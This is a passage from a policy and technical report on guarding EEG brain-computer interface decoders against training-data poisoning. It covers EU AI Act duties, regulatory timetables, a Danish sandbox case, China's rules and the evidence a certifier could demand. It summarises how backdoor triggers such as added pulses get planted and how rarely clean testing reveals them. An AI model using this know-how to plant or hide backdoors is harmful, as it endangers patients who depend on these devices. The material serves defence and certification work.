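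According to MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board, high-risk status under the AI Act doesn't raise a device's class under the MDR. The guidance also describes a single assessment covering both laws, as Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, notes in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*. The manufacturer prepares one set of technical documentation for both.

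### What Articles 10 and 15 demand

Article 10 covers the data used for training, validation and testing. The provider, usually the manufacturer for a medical device, must have suitable practices for recording where the data came from and how they were labelled and cleaned. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

These duties would help against some kinds of poisoning. A manufacturer that records the origin of every dataset can at least find and remove a suspect one. A proper check for errors might catch flipped labels, but it would miss an attack like that of Liu and colleagues, which leaves every label correct. The requirement for representative data limits how aggressively a manufacturer can filter out recordings from unusual patients.

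Article 15 explicitly covers data poisoning. The provider must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data. The same duty covers evasion attacks and model poisoning, which means tampering with pretrained components. A separate provision covers systems that keep learning after sale, whose biased outputs could influence their later inputs. It is relevant to a decoder that recalibrates itself, though it concerns feedback loops in general rather than attacks specifically.

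This requirement is stronger than its counterpart in the United States, which is only a recommendation. However, Article 15 doesn't prescribe a test for backdoors or set a limit on attack success, and "where appropriate" is open to interpretation. One manufacturer might search its decoder for triggers, while another might only check that nobody altered a dataset after download. A notified body would have to decide whether that was enough.

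Where relevant and necessary, the notified body can get full access to the training, validation and testing data, and it can ask for further tests if the manufacturer's evidence doesn't satisfy it. Its staff could then compare contributors' data or look for repeating pulses themselves, but the law doesn't give them a reliable method for finding a backdoor.

A supplier of a model or component for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to give the manufacturer the information it needs. This rule doesn't apply to someone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A laboratory that releases a small pretrained EEG network under such a licence therefore doesn't have to tell the manufacturer how it trained the network. The manufacturer is still responsible for the finished device, but may have nobody to ask about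 the training.

### The timetable after the Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed high-risk duties for medical devices by a year from their original start date of 2 August 2027. The Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and took effect three days later. As of October 2026, the main dates are:

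| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which AI Act duties may be limited because other product laws already offer equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses in Annex III |
| 27 January 2028 | Notified bodies designated only under other product laws, such as the MDR, lose their temporary power to assess high-risk AI |
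| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply, even if sold earlier |

The January 2028 date follows from an 18-month period described in the Omnibus recitals, and it comes six months before the duties for medical devices begin. A notified body that wants to continue after January 2028 will need its own designation under the AI Act. Team-NB complains that legislators made little progress on designation in almost two years, and that one extra year doesn't make up for it. If few bodies are ready in time, manufacturers may have to wait for an assessment.

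A new list of codes sets out what each notified body is competent to assess. A body that assesses EEG decoders would probably need the code for medical devices and another for machine learning on "signal and audio data". The list has no code for security against poisoning, so a body could hold both codes even if none of its staff had looked for a backdoor before.

Many devices already on sale will be exempt from the new requirements for years. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements until it makes a significant change to the design.

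Suppose a company starts selling a seizure detector in June 2028 and discovers two years later that its decoder has a backdoor. It removes the poisoned recordings and retrains the decoder. It isn't clear whether new parameters in the same network count as a significant change to the design. If they do, the repair would make the device subject to the full AI Act, which might tempt the company to delay the repair. The MDR would still require the company to deal with a known danger to patients.

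### Will medical devices stay under the AI Act?

The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act applies to them directly, alongside medical device law. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in Section B, and equivalent requirements have to come through the law for those products instead.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. The industry association MedTech Europe had also wanted medical devices to follow a single set of rules, but legislators moved only machinery. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany.

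The question is still open because the proposal is part of a wider revision of the MDR, which appears to be pending as of October 2026. Taylor Wessing expects legislators to settle how the two laws fit together mainly through that revision (*Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

Team-NB argues that the choice of section doesn't affect what developers must do, because a move to Section B would have put the AI Act's requirements into the MDR. That is true only if legislators transfer all the requirements. For machinery, the Omnibus obliges the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The MDR requires information security and protection against unauthorised access but doesn't mention training data, so without a similar obligation for medical devices, a move could remove the only explicit duty to guard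 against data poisoning.

The Commission could also narrow the duties without moving medical devices. It may limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 where another law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. Dropping the poisoning duty on that basis would be difficult to justify, because the Omnibus describes vulnerability to attack as one of the AI-specific risks for which the AI Act supplements existing product laws.

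### The BrainCapture case

BrainCapture, a spin-out from the Technical University of Denmark, makes EEG equipment for diagnosing conditions such as epilepsy in places without specialists. Its sources of recordings include clinics in Kenya and the Philippines, which send them to a cloud service. BrainCapture checks the recordings there before experts elsewhere make the diagnosis. The company now wants a transformer model to classify the recordings as normal or abnormal.

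Denmark's data protection authority and its digital government agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, advised BrainCapture in a regulatory sandbox, a programme that gives companies free legal guidance on a real project. Their final report, published in June 2026, doesn't certify or approve the product.

BrainCapture trains its model on open-source EEG, datasets from partners and recordings from its own devices, so poisoned recordings could enter through any of these sources. During development, the company also trains the model on patients' incoming recordings before a specialist has made the diagnosis, although only the development team sees the output. Someone who could alter files at one clinic or in the cloud might therefore get poisoned recordings into the training data quite quickly.

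Digitaliseringsstyrelsen doesn't discuss this possibility. It says BrainCapture must make sure that others collected and shared outside recordings lawfully. A dataset could pass that check and still contain a backdoor. One reason for the omission is that the guidance on the AI Act covered how to classify the system, not how to meet Articles 10 and 15.

The agencies did not make a final classification of BrainCapture's system, but they found that it would be high-risk under the AI Act if it counts as a medical device, because diagnostic software is in class IIa or higher under the MDR and must be assessed by a notified body. They also saw strong arguments that sorting people by health information inferred from their EEG could be "biometric categorisation", a high-risk use in Annex III of the AI Act.

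That second route could bring the deadline forward by eight months, to 2 December 2027. Under the Omnibus, a system covered by both routes follows the medical device assessment. Its article on dates doesn't specify which start date applies, so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier one.

According to the guidance on personal data, while BrainCapture stores recordings for hospitals together with identifying details, the recordings are probably personal data, and therefore health data. After a hospital's contract ends and BrainCapture has deleted those details, the recordings might be anonymous. Experts would have to judge this from the precision of the equipment, what the patient was doing and how much time has passed. If the recordings are anonymous, BrainCapture does not need a legal basis under data protection law to train on them.

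This gives BrainCapture a reason to delete the information it would need after an attack, including the time and place of each recording. Without that information, the company might know that some trials contain a strange pulse but not which clinic they came from or what else arrived that week. Data protection law also requires security for personal data, but that duty ends once the data are truly anonymous.

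BrainCapture could reduce the conflict by keeping a code for the clinic and a hash of each file. A code for a village clinic that records three people a month could be riskier than one for a hospital with thousands of patients, which might identify nobody. The company would have to assess whether it or anyone helping it could reasonably identify a patient from the remaining data.

By contrast, a patient who withdraws consent can require BrainCapture to stop using their recordings, so the company must be able to find them. The records it uses to do this would also let it remove a poisoned contribution. But the data protection authority thinks patients can rarely give consent freely during treatment, so consent may not be the usual legal basis for training on their recordings.

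The agencies also point out that data protection law and the AI Act both require risk assessment, documentation and accountability, and they advise organisations to combine this work for the two laws. BrainCapture could include threats to the integrity of its recordings in the same assessment, though the agencies don't suggest this. The Omnibus creates a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. That basis doesn't cover searching for tampering, so a company inspecting patients' EEG for poisoned data would need another one.

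BrainCapture's longer-term plan would make a backdoor more dangerous. At first, its staff will check every result before abnormal recordings go to health professionals. Later, the company hopes to let the model discard normal recordings without human review. If a trigger then made the model return "normal", no specialist would see the patient's EEG. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen warns that ordinary errors could cause the same harm and considers this a reason not to exempt the system from the high-risk rules. Human checks help only if staff don't simply accept the model's answer, and the agencies warn that they may do so even in the first stage.

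### Headsets between wellness and medicine

Under the MDR, as under US law, a company can keep an EEG headset outside the device rules by declaring a non-medical purpose, such as measuring "focus" or "calm". The MDR covers some equipment without a medical purpose, including devices that stimulate the brain through the skull, but not headsets that only record EEG.

The AI Act may still apply to some of these headsets. A headset that claims to detect its wearer's emotions could be high-risk under Annex III from 2 December 2027. Its maker would then have to guard against data poisoning eight months before the maker of a hospital's seizure detector must. A headset that only measures sleep or tiredness would probably fall outside this category, because the Act doesn't treat physical states as emotions.

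In March 2026, the German Ethics Council heard proposals for products on this border. In *Consumer neurotech*, Bernáez Timón presented figures from work by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, that was still awaiting publication. Consumer companies make up 60% of neurotechnology firms worldwide, and 64% of consumer neurotechnology companies use EEG. Between 40% and 50% of wellness companies don't disclose, even in their terms and conditions, that their products lack medical certification. A similar share of companies offer no scientific evidence for their claims.

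Bernáez Timón proposed five measures:

- oversight at EU level, with guidance, certification and reporting of harmful incidents
- a mandatory label covering effectiveness, safety, data and ethics
- stricter rules on marketing and health claims
- help for small companies in complying with existing laws
- safe ways to pass data from consumer devices into healthcare

None of the five specifically addresses tampering with data. Incident reporting would probably help most, because repeated unexplained failures in one product could lead someone to examine its decoder. The label might help if it said where a company got its training data, but the proposed label would inform buyers without keeping products off the market.

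Passing data from consumer headsets into healthcare would give doctors long recordings from daily life, which may be useful for prevention and research, but it could also increase the risk of poisoning. Anyone who buys a headset might be able to get altered recordings into a hospital's records and, if developers later train on those records, into the training data of a medical decoder. The proposal mentions protecting patients' privacy during the transfer, but checking for altered recordings would have to be a separate step.

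### China

China has no law specifically on brain-computer interfaces. It regulates medical ones as medical devices, which it divides into three risk classes. Zhu and colleagues explain that implanted interfaces and devices that stimulate the brain from outside are in class III, the strictest. General EEG equipment is in class II. Provincial authorities register class II devices made in China, while the National Medical Products Administration registers imported class II devices and all class III devices.

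The requirements for a clinical study also depend on the device's class. According to Zhu and colleagues, any suitable institution that has completed the filing procedure can test a class II interface. Class III studies need approval from the national regulator and must take place in top-grade hospitals. Innovative devices can get priority review, but few interfaces have qualified. NEO, a wireless implant developed by Tsinghua University and the company Neuracle, was the first to enter that process, in August 2024.

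This division suits the risks of surgery and stimulation better than the risks of a bad decoder. A reviewer who saw an EEG device mainly as a low-risk sensor could overlook the harm a wrong command can do, although the device's class doesn't prevent the reviewer from asking about it.

Chinese standards for brain-computer interfaces are at an early stage. A terminology standard for medical devices that use them took effect on 1 January 2026, but it only defines terms and doesn't include security tests. The device regulator's 2022 guidance on registering AI medical devices is more relevant because it covers how manufacturers collect, label and organise their data. A 2024 national framework on AI safety lists poisoned training data as a risk, but it is voluntary and doesn't set requirements for medical devices.

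China's ethics guidelines for brain-computer interface research, issued in February 2024, require an ethics committee to approve which brain data researchers collect and who may access the data. Limiting access could make tampering harder, though Zhu and colleagues find the provisions too broad to be a practical guide to protecting the data.

China's Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to get separate consent for sensitive information, which probably includes brain data, and to explain why it needs the information. The company must ask for consent again if it changes the purpose, the method of processing or the kind of data. A manufacturer that wants to train a new decoder on old recordings therefore needs to know whose they are and what each person agreed to. Records of that consent would help it trace a poisoned batch, but they don't show whether anyone altered the signal.

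## What evidence could show a certifier that a decoder is not poisoned?

A certifier, such as a notified body or an FDA reviewer, can't rule out a backdoor based on a decoder's good score on clean data. Other kinds of evidence help more, but each misses some form of poisoning, so a manufacturer needs several.

### Why a clean test isn't enough

Accuracy on clean trials can fail to reveal poisoning. In one P300 comparison in the preprint by Meng and colleagues, EEGNet's accuracy on clean trials was 0.667 after training on unpoisoned data and 0.664 after training on poisoned data. When the researchers added the pulse to the test trials, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time.

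Each test set held about 3,300 trials. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a measured accuracy p and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.667 × 0.333/3,300) ≈ 0.008.

The loss of 0.003 is less than half a standard error, so a certifier who tested each decoder once couldn't tell them apart. To detect that loss four times out of five, the certifier would need roughly 390,000 clean trials per decoder, or recordings from almost 120 people like those in the study.

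Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats trials as independent. Trials from one person share the same brain, fatigue and cap fit, so 3,300 of them provide less information than 3,300 independent trials would. They also provide little evidence of how the decoder would perform on someone else.

The same pulse reduced clean accuracy more for xDAWN with logistic regression, from 0.638 to 0.602. That drop is more than four standard errors, and a certifier with an unpoisoned copy for comparison might well ask about it. But a certifier normally sees only the decoder that the manufacturer submits, and 0.602 on its own looks ordinary for a noisy signal. A larger clean test wouldn't help much, because it would still lack the trigger.

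### Records of origin and custody

Provenance records show who recorded each EEG file, where and with what equipment, who labelled it, and who has handled it since. *AI Data Security* (2025) gives official advice on keeping these records. The US National Security Agency published it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice isn't binding and is aimed mainly at government, defence and critical infrastructure, not at device makers.

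The NSA recommends a signed ledger where people can add entries but can't change earlier ones without detection. If someone later finds a strange pulse in one clinic's files, the manufacturer can use the ledger to find all of that clinic's files and every decoder trained on them.

Poisoned data can still have good records. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, the malicious contributor supplied real EEG from a real person, so accurate records of the recording session would have shown nothing wrong. The NSA makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a file. They help people judge where the content came from, but can't establish that it is true.

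A common format would at least make records from different laboratories easier to compare. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Brain-computer interfaces — Data format for noninvasive brain information collection* (2026) specifies the basic data elements, metadata and annotations for noninvasive brain recordings.

### Hashes and signatures

A digital signature links a file's hash to an identity. The hospital calculates the hash of a recording and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the hospital signed this exact file.

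A valid signature shows only that the data have not changed since signing. If a technician adds a pulse to some trials before the hospital signs the files, the manufacturer will later find the signature valid and train on the poisoned trials. If the amplifier signed each recording as it was made, the technician could not alter the file before it was signed, but an attacker could still tamper with the amplifier or add the pulse by radio during the session.

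Developers usually filter EEG recordings and cut them into trials before training, and sometimes relabel them. Each step produces a new file with a new hash. The NSA advises organisations to sign the original data and to have anyone who changes it sign the new version. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate, and if the check fails, stop the run and audit the data. With the original files and the preparation scripts, a certifier could also repeat the steps and confirm that they produce the files used for training.

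Hashes are good at detecting swapped copies of a dataset. Some large image datasets are only lists of web links, and the NSA warns that someone can buy expired domains on such a list and replace the images, in some cases for as little as $60. EEG datasets usually come as complete files, which makes this attack harder, but an attacker could still post an altered copy on another site. A hash published by the original laboratory would expose the substitution, provided the attacker couldn't replace the hash too.

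### An inventory of datasets and pretrained networks

The software bill of materials that US law requires doesn't have to list training data. A manufacturer could add an inventory that lists the version, hash and supplier of each dataset, its share of the training trials, and the decoders that use it. For a pretrained network, the inventory should also name the data used to pretrain it.

The NSA advises organisations to ask dataset and model suppliers for a formal certification that their products contain no *known* compromised data. A supplier can honestly sign this for a poisoned dataset if nobody has detected the poisoning. The certification is still useful because it gives the manufacturer someone to contact and the supplier a reason to check.

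An inventory is most useful after someone discovers poisoned data, since it can't reveal poison that nobody has discovered. If a laboratory announces that someone tampered with its public P300 dataset, a manufacturer can use its inventory to identify the affected decoders the same day. Without one, it may have to reconstruct years of training from old emails and the memories of former employees.

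### Training a second decoder

A certifier could retrain the decoder on the manufacturer's data. If the new decoder behaves like the submitted one, including on inputs with candidate triggers, that is some evidence that nobody replaced the finished model file. The comparison cannot show whether the data were poisoned, because poisoned trials would create the same backdoor in the new decoder.

Training a second decoder on separately sourced data is more informative, because an attacker would have to tamper with both sources to make the same trigger work on both decoders. The two datasets should therefore have no contributors, suppliers or labelling contractors in common, and the decoders should not start from the same pretrained network.

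Comparing the two decoders on clean trials won't reveal a backdoor. If each is right two thirds of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 44% of two-class trials even without a backdoor. The second decoder is more useful as a reference in a search for triggers, or as a check during use. The NSA similarly suggests combining several distinct models, since poison may affect only some of them.

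Suppose a speller has 36 characters, and each of its two decoders picks the right one 90% of the time. If the speller types a character only when both agree, and their errors are independent, it types 81% of the user's selections correctly, compared with 90% for one decoder alone. An attacker who controls one decoder can type a false character only when the other makes the same mistake. If the other decoder's errors are spread evenly over the 35 wrong characters, that happens about once in 350 attempts. The attacker can still block the speller by making the decoders disagree. Because the user has to repeat more selections even when there is no attack, it may be better to require agreement only for important messages, such as consent to treatment.

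The main obstacle is finding enough separate data. A manufacturer with 60 contributors could divide them by hospital and train two decoders on 30 people each, but both would probably be less accurate than one trained on all 60.

### Searching for triggers

Testers can add many candidate triggers to clean trials and check whether the decoder's output changes. They should be independent of the developer, who may have made the same mistaken assumptions when designing the decoder and its tests. They could start with EEGle, the framework behind the NERVE attacks.

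A search that finds nothing still provides a number. If a trigger works with probability p, the chance that it fails in all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the trigger fails in all 300 tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it works less than about 1% of the time. A trigger that worked more often would fail 300 times in a row less than 5% of the time.

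This bound holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose the 300 trials come from ten people, and the trigger works on either all of a person's trials or none. The tester then has only ten independent results, and the bound is about 26%.

Another difficulty is that an added pulse sometimes changes the answer of an unpoisoned decoder. In the comparison above, an unpoisoned EEGNet labelled 0.65% of the pulsed trials "target". At that rate, a clean decoder would have only about a 14% chance of labelling none of 300 pulsed trials "target". On the error-response data, the strongest pulse changed the answer of an unpoisoned DeepCNN on 28% of trials.

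A tester could instead count a trigger as successful only if it changes more than half of the answers. Then n is the number of triggers tested. If a tester draws 300 pulses at random from a specified range of heights, widths and rhythms and none succeeds, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of the pulses in that range would succeed. This test would miss weaker backdoors, such as one that works 17% of the time.

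The bound covers only the range of pulses the tester sampled, and an attacker, who doesn't choose at random, may use a filter, a pattern of blinks or a pulse outside that range. Within the range, the attacker's need for a robust trigger makes the backdoor easier to find. A backdoor that responds to 5% of the pulses in the range would escape 300 random draws about once in five million searches, but one that responds to only 0.1% would escape about three times in four.

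Certifiers could also measure how reliably the testers find backdoors by planting known ones in practice decoders, mixing these with clean decoders and asking the testers to identify the poisoned ones. If the testers found all of 20 planted backdoors, the certifier could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 14% of backdoors of that kind. The certifier should report both the miss rate and the share of clean decoders wrongly flagged, because a team that flagged half of the clean decoders would be of little use even if it found every backdoor.

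### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the manufacturer sends a new decoder to a few users, watches for problems and then sends it to everyone else. If 50 users have no trouble, then by the same formula an ordinary fault probably affects fewer than about 6% of users. That reasoning doesn't work for a backdoor, because the attacker can wait until the release is complete to trigger it. Staging mainly limits how many people a crude attack or a careless mistake can affect.

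Rollback means returning to an earlier decoder when something goes wrong. Schroder and colleagues recommend it for implants, together with integrity checks when an update is downloaded, transferred and installed. Rollback helps against poisoning only if the earlier decoder predates the poisoning. After a gradual attack on the training data, the previous version may be almost as bad as the current one, so the manufacturer should also keep the version that the certifier originally approved.

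The archive also needs protection. Bagley and colleagues write that an attacker could substitute a malicious decoder in a model registry, the store from which devices fetch new versions. The device should therefore check the manufacturer's signature on old versions as well as new ones.

### A safety case for a speller

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a device is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, the manufacturer of a hypothetical P300 speller for people with advanced ALS might record EEG from 40 people at two hospitals and take recordings of another 20 from a public dataset. The main claim in its safety case would be that poisoning is unlikely and that, if it happens, carers won't act on a false message about treatment and the user won't be left without a way to communicate.

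| Stage | Claim | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial approval | Common triggers don't work, and the manufacturer can trace every recording | Signed files and inventory; second decoder trained without the public dataset; outside search of 300 pulses and 300 filters | Other kinds of trigger; an insider with access to both sources |
| Calibration for each user | The user's own sessions can't quietly turn a sound decoder into a dangerous one | Signed sessions; limit on change from the approved decoder; automatic trigger test | A signal added before the device signs the session |
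| Retraining | Each new version gets the same checks as the first | Limit on each user's share of the data; new trigger search; staged release | An attacker who controls many accounts or waits for full release |
| Monitoring in use | Someone will notice a serious fault and restore communication | A second way to communicate; stored EEG; earlier decoders ready to install | A rare trigger that changes a few unimportant letters |

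At initial approval, the certifier should examine most closely the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. The second decoder is useful only if the public dataset and the hospital recordings are separate. If the same contractor labelled both, the argument is much weaker, even if every document in the file is accurate.

Calibration needs a check for poisoning that doesn't tire the patient. The software can add stored triggers to the calibration trials the patient has already completed, so the test takes only computing time. To catch gradual poisoning, the software should also compare the calibrated decoder with the approved one instead of with last week's.

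The limit on each user's share of the retraining data has to be below 1%, because poisoning that much of the data was usually enough for an attack to succeed in the P300 experiments. A cap of 0.2% would be safer, but it requires at least 500 contributors, and a new speller may not have that many users for years. Until then, the manufacturer would have to examine each person's contribution or leave users' sessions out of the shared decoder. The NSA says organisations should validate a model again whenever new data or user feedback enters it, and should protect those data as carefully as the original training set.

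NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, as long as those are few. A certifier shouldn't give this measure much weight in a safety case, because extra clean text didn't protect the language models described earlier, and it is still unknown whether extra clean data would protect EEG decoders.

Monitoring the speller means watching both its accuracy and the incoming EEG. According to the NSA, slow changes are more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to be an attack. This rule is risky for EEG because gradual poisoning can pass for natural drift, and abrupt changes often have harmless causes, such as a loose electrode or a new cap. The speller's manufacturer should investigate either pattern and, with the user's permission, keep the raw EEG from around each reported failure.

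The second way to communicate improves safety more than any of the statistics. If a carer uses it to confirm every request about medication or treatment, a false message does much less harm, whatever caused it. For users who have lost all eye movement, the manufacturer would have to find another independent check or restrict what carers may do based on a typed message alone. The safety case should state this limit, because these users need the speller most.

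### Which standards could a certifier use?

No standard yet gives a certifier a ready-made test for a poisoned EEG decoder. Existing standards mostly cover the manufacturer's processes. IEC's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2021), known as IEC 81001-5-1, sets requirements for developing and maintaining health software securely. An auditor can use it to check whether a company has orderly processes for handling security flaws, but a company with excellent processes could still train its decoder on a poisoned public dataset.

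AAMI's *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), a companion to the risk management standard ISO 14971, deals more directly with trained models. The trade journalist Barbella (2023) reports that it grew out of a 2022 report, the first AI-related guidance to get its level of recognition from the FDA. BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* explains that British and American panels agreed on a common text, which they hoped would become the basis for international guidance.

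In mid-2026 ISO had a draft of ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. Its subjects include data management, information security and model training. According to BSI, it also covers retraining and monitoring after release. The draft doesn't change the requirements of ISO 14971, so a manufacturer will still have to decide how much evidence about poisoning is enough.

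Standards specifically for brain-computer interfaces are at an earlier stage. The international committee for them, SC 43, excludes implants and medical applications from its scope. As of March 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), it had published a vocabulary, a collection of use cases and the data format mentioned above. It was still preparing ISO/IEC 27578, on security threats to these interfaces, and ISO/IEC TS 27574, on testing and monitoring non-medical ones after sale.

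The medical exclusion is less strict than it sounds. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 43's *SC 43 Business Plan 2025* (2025) says the committee is responsible for the information technology standards that medical applications depend on. The committee has also received a proposal on using non-invasive interfaces for disorders of consciousness, and has a group reviewing its scope. The plan calls standardisation in the field "still in its infancy" and mentions testing and certification only as possible future work.

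Europe has its own committee, whose scope, as given in CEN's *JTC 26*, includes safety requirements and specifications for checking conformity. The committee had published no standards by May 2026.

Researchers' recommendations don't fill the gap either. Schroder and colleagues want regulators to require proof that manufacturers have trained their models against adversarial attacks, but such proof would be relevant mainly to evasion rather than poisoning. Bagley and colleagues note that BCI data streams still lack agreed protections comparable to TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic.

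### Cost and access

The documents are cheap for a company. IEC 81001-5-1 costs 335 Swiss francs, and the AAMI guide starts at about €274. The work is expensive, especially collecting separate EEG data and paying outside testers.

The cost of this evidence is harder to recover in a small market. Suppose, for illustration, that a second dataset and a trigger search cost €200,000. A company with 40,000 users could recover that with €5 from each, but a company that makes a speller for 400 people would need €500 from each. It would also have to pay at least part of the cost again for every major retraining.

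Small companies also have fewer people who can do the work. Bagley and colleagues suggest that these companies hire an outside security provider to protect their ordinary computer systems, but add that such providers lack the expertise for many problems specific to brain interfaces. The NSA advises organisations that can't afford to check web-crawled data not to use it. Applied to public EEG datasets, the same advice would affect small manufacturers most, because they rely on free recordings when they can't afford to collect their own.

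Delay also harms patients. If a certifier holds back a useful speller for a year, someone with ALS may lose a year of conversation, and some patients will die before it arrives. That harm is far more certain than a kind of attack nobody has yet confirmed in practice. A certifier would struggle to justify refusing a speller only because its manufacturer couldn't afford a second dataset, provided the users had another way to confirm important messages.

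Certifiers could reasonably ask every manufacturer for the less demanding measures: an inventory, hashes, signed updates, an archive of earlier decoders and a basic trigger search. They could reserve independent retraining and extensive outside testing for devices, such as wheelchairs, whose errors can injure someone before anyone can intervene, and for software that discards recordings it labels normal without human review. A speller for people with no other means of communication would fall between these groups, because a poisoned decoder could seriously harm its users, but so could never getting the device.

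A public body or a group of manufacturers could lower the cost of this evidence, without lowering the standard, by paying for one carefully supervised reference dataset and a library of triggers that every certifier could use. The dataset would be an attractive target because poisoning it could affect many products at once. Manufacturers should therefore use it to check their decoders and not as their only source of training data. Attackers could also learn from a published library which triggers to avoid, so testers would need to keep part of it secret and change it regularly.
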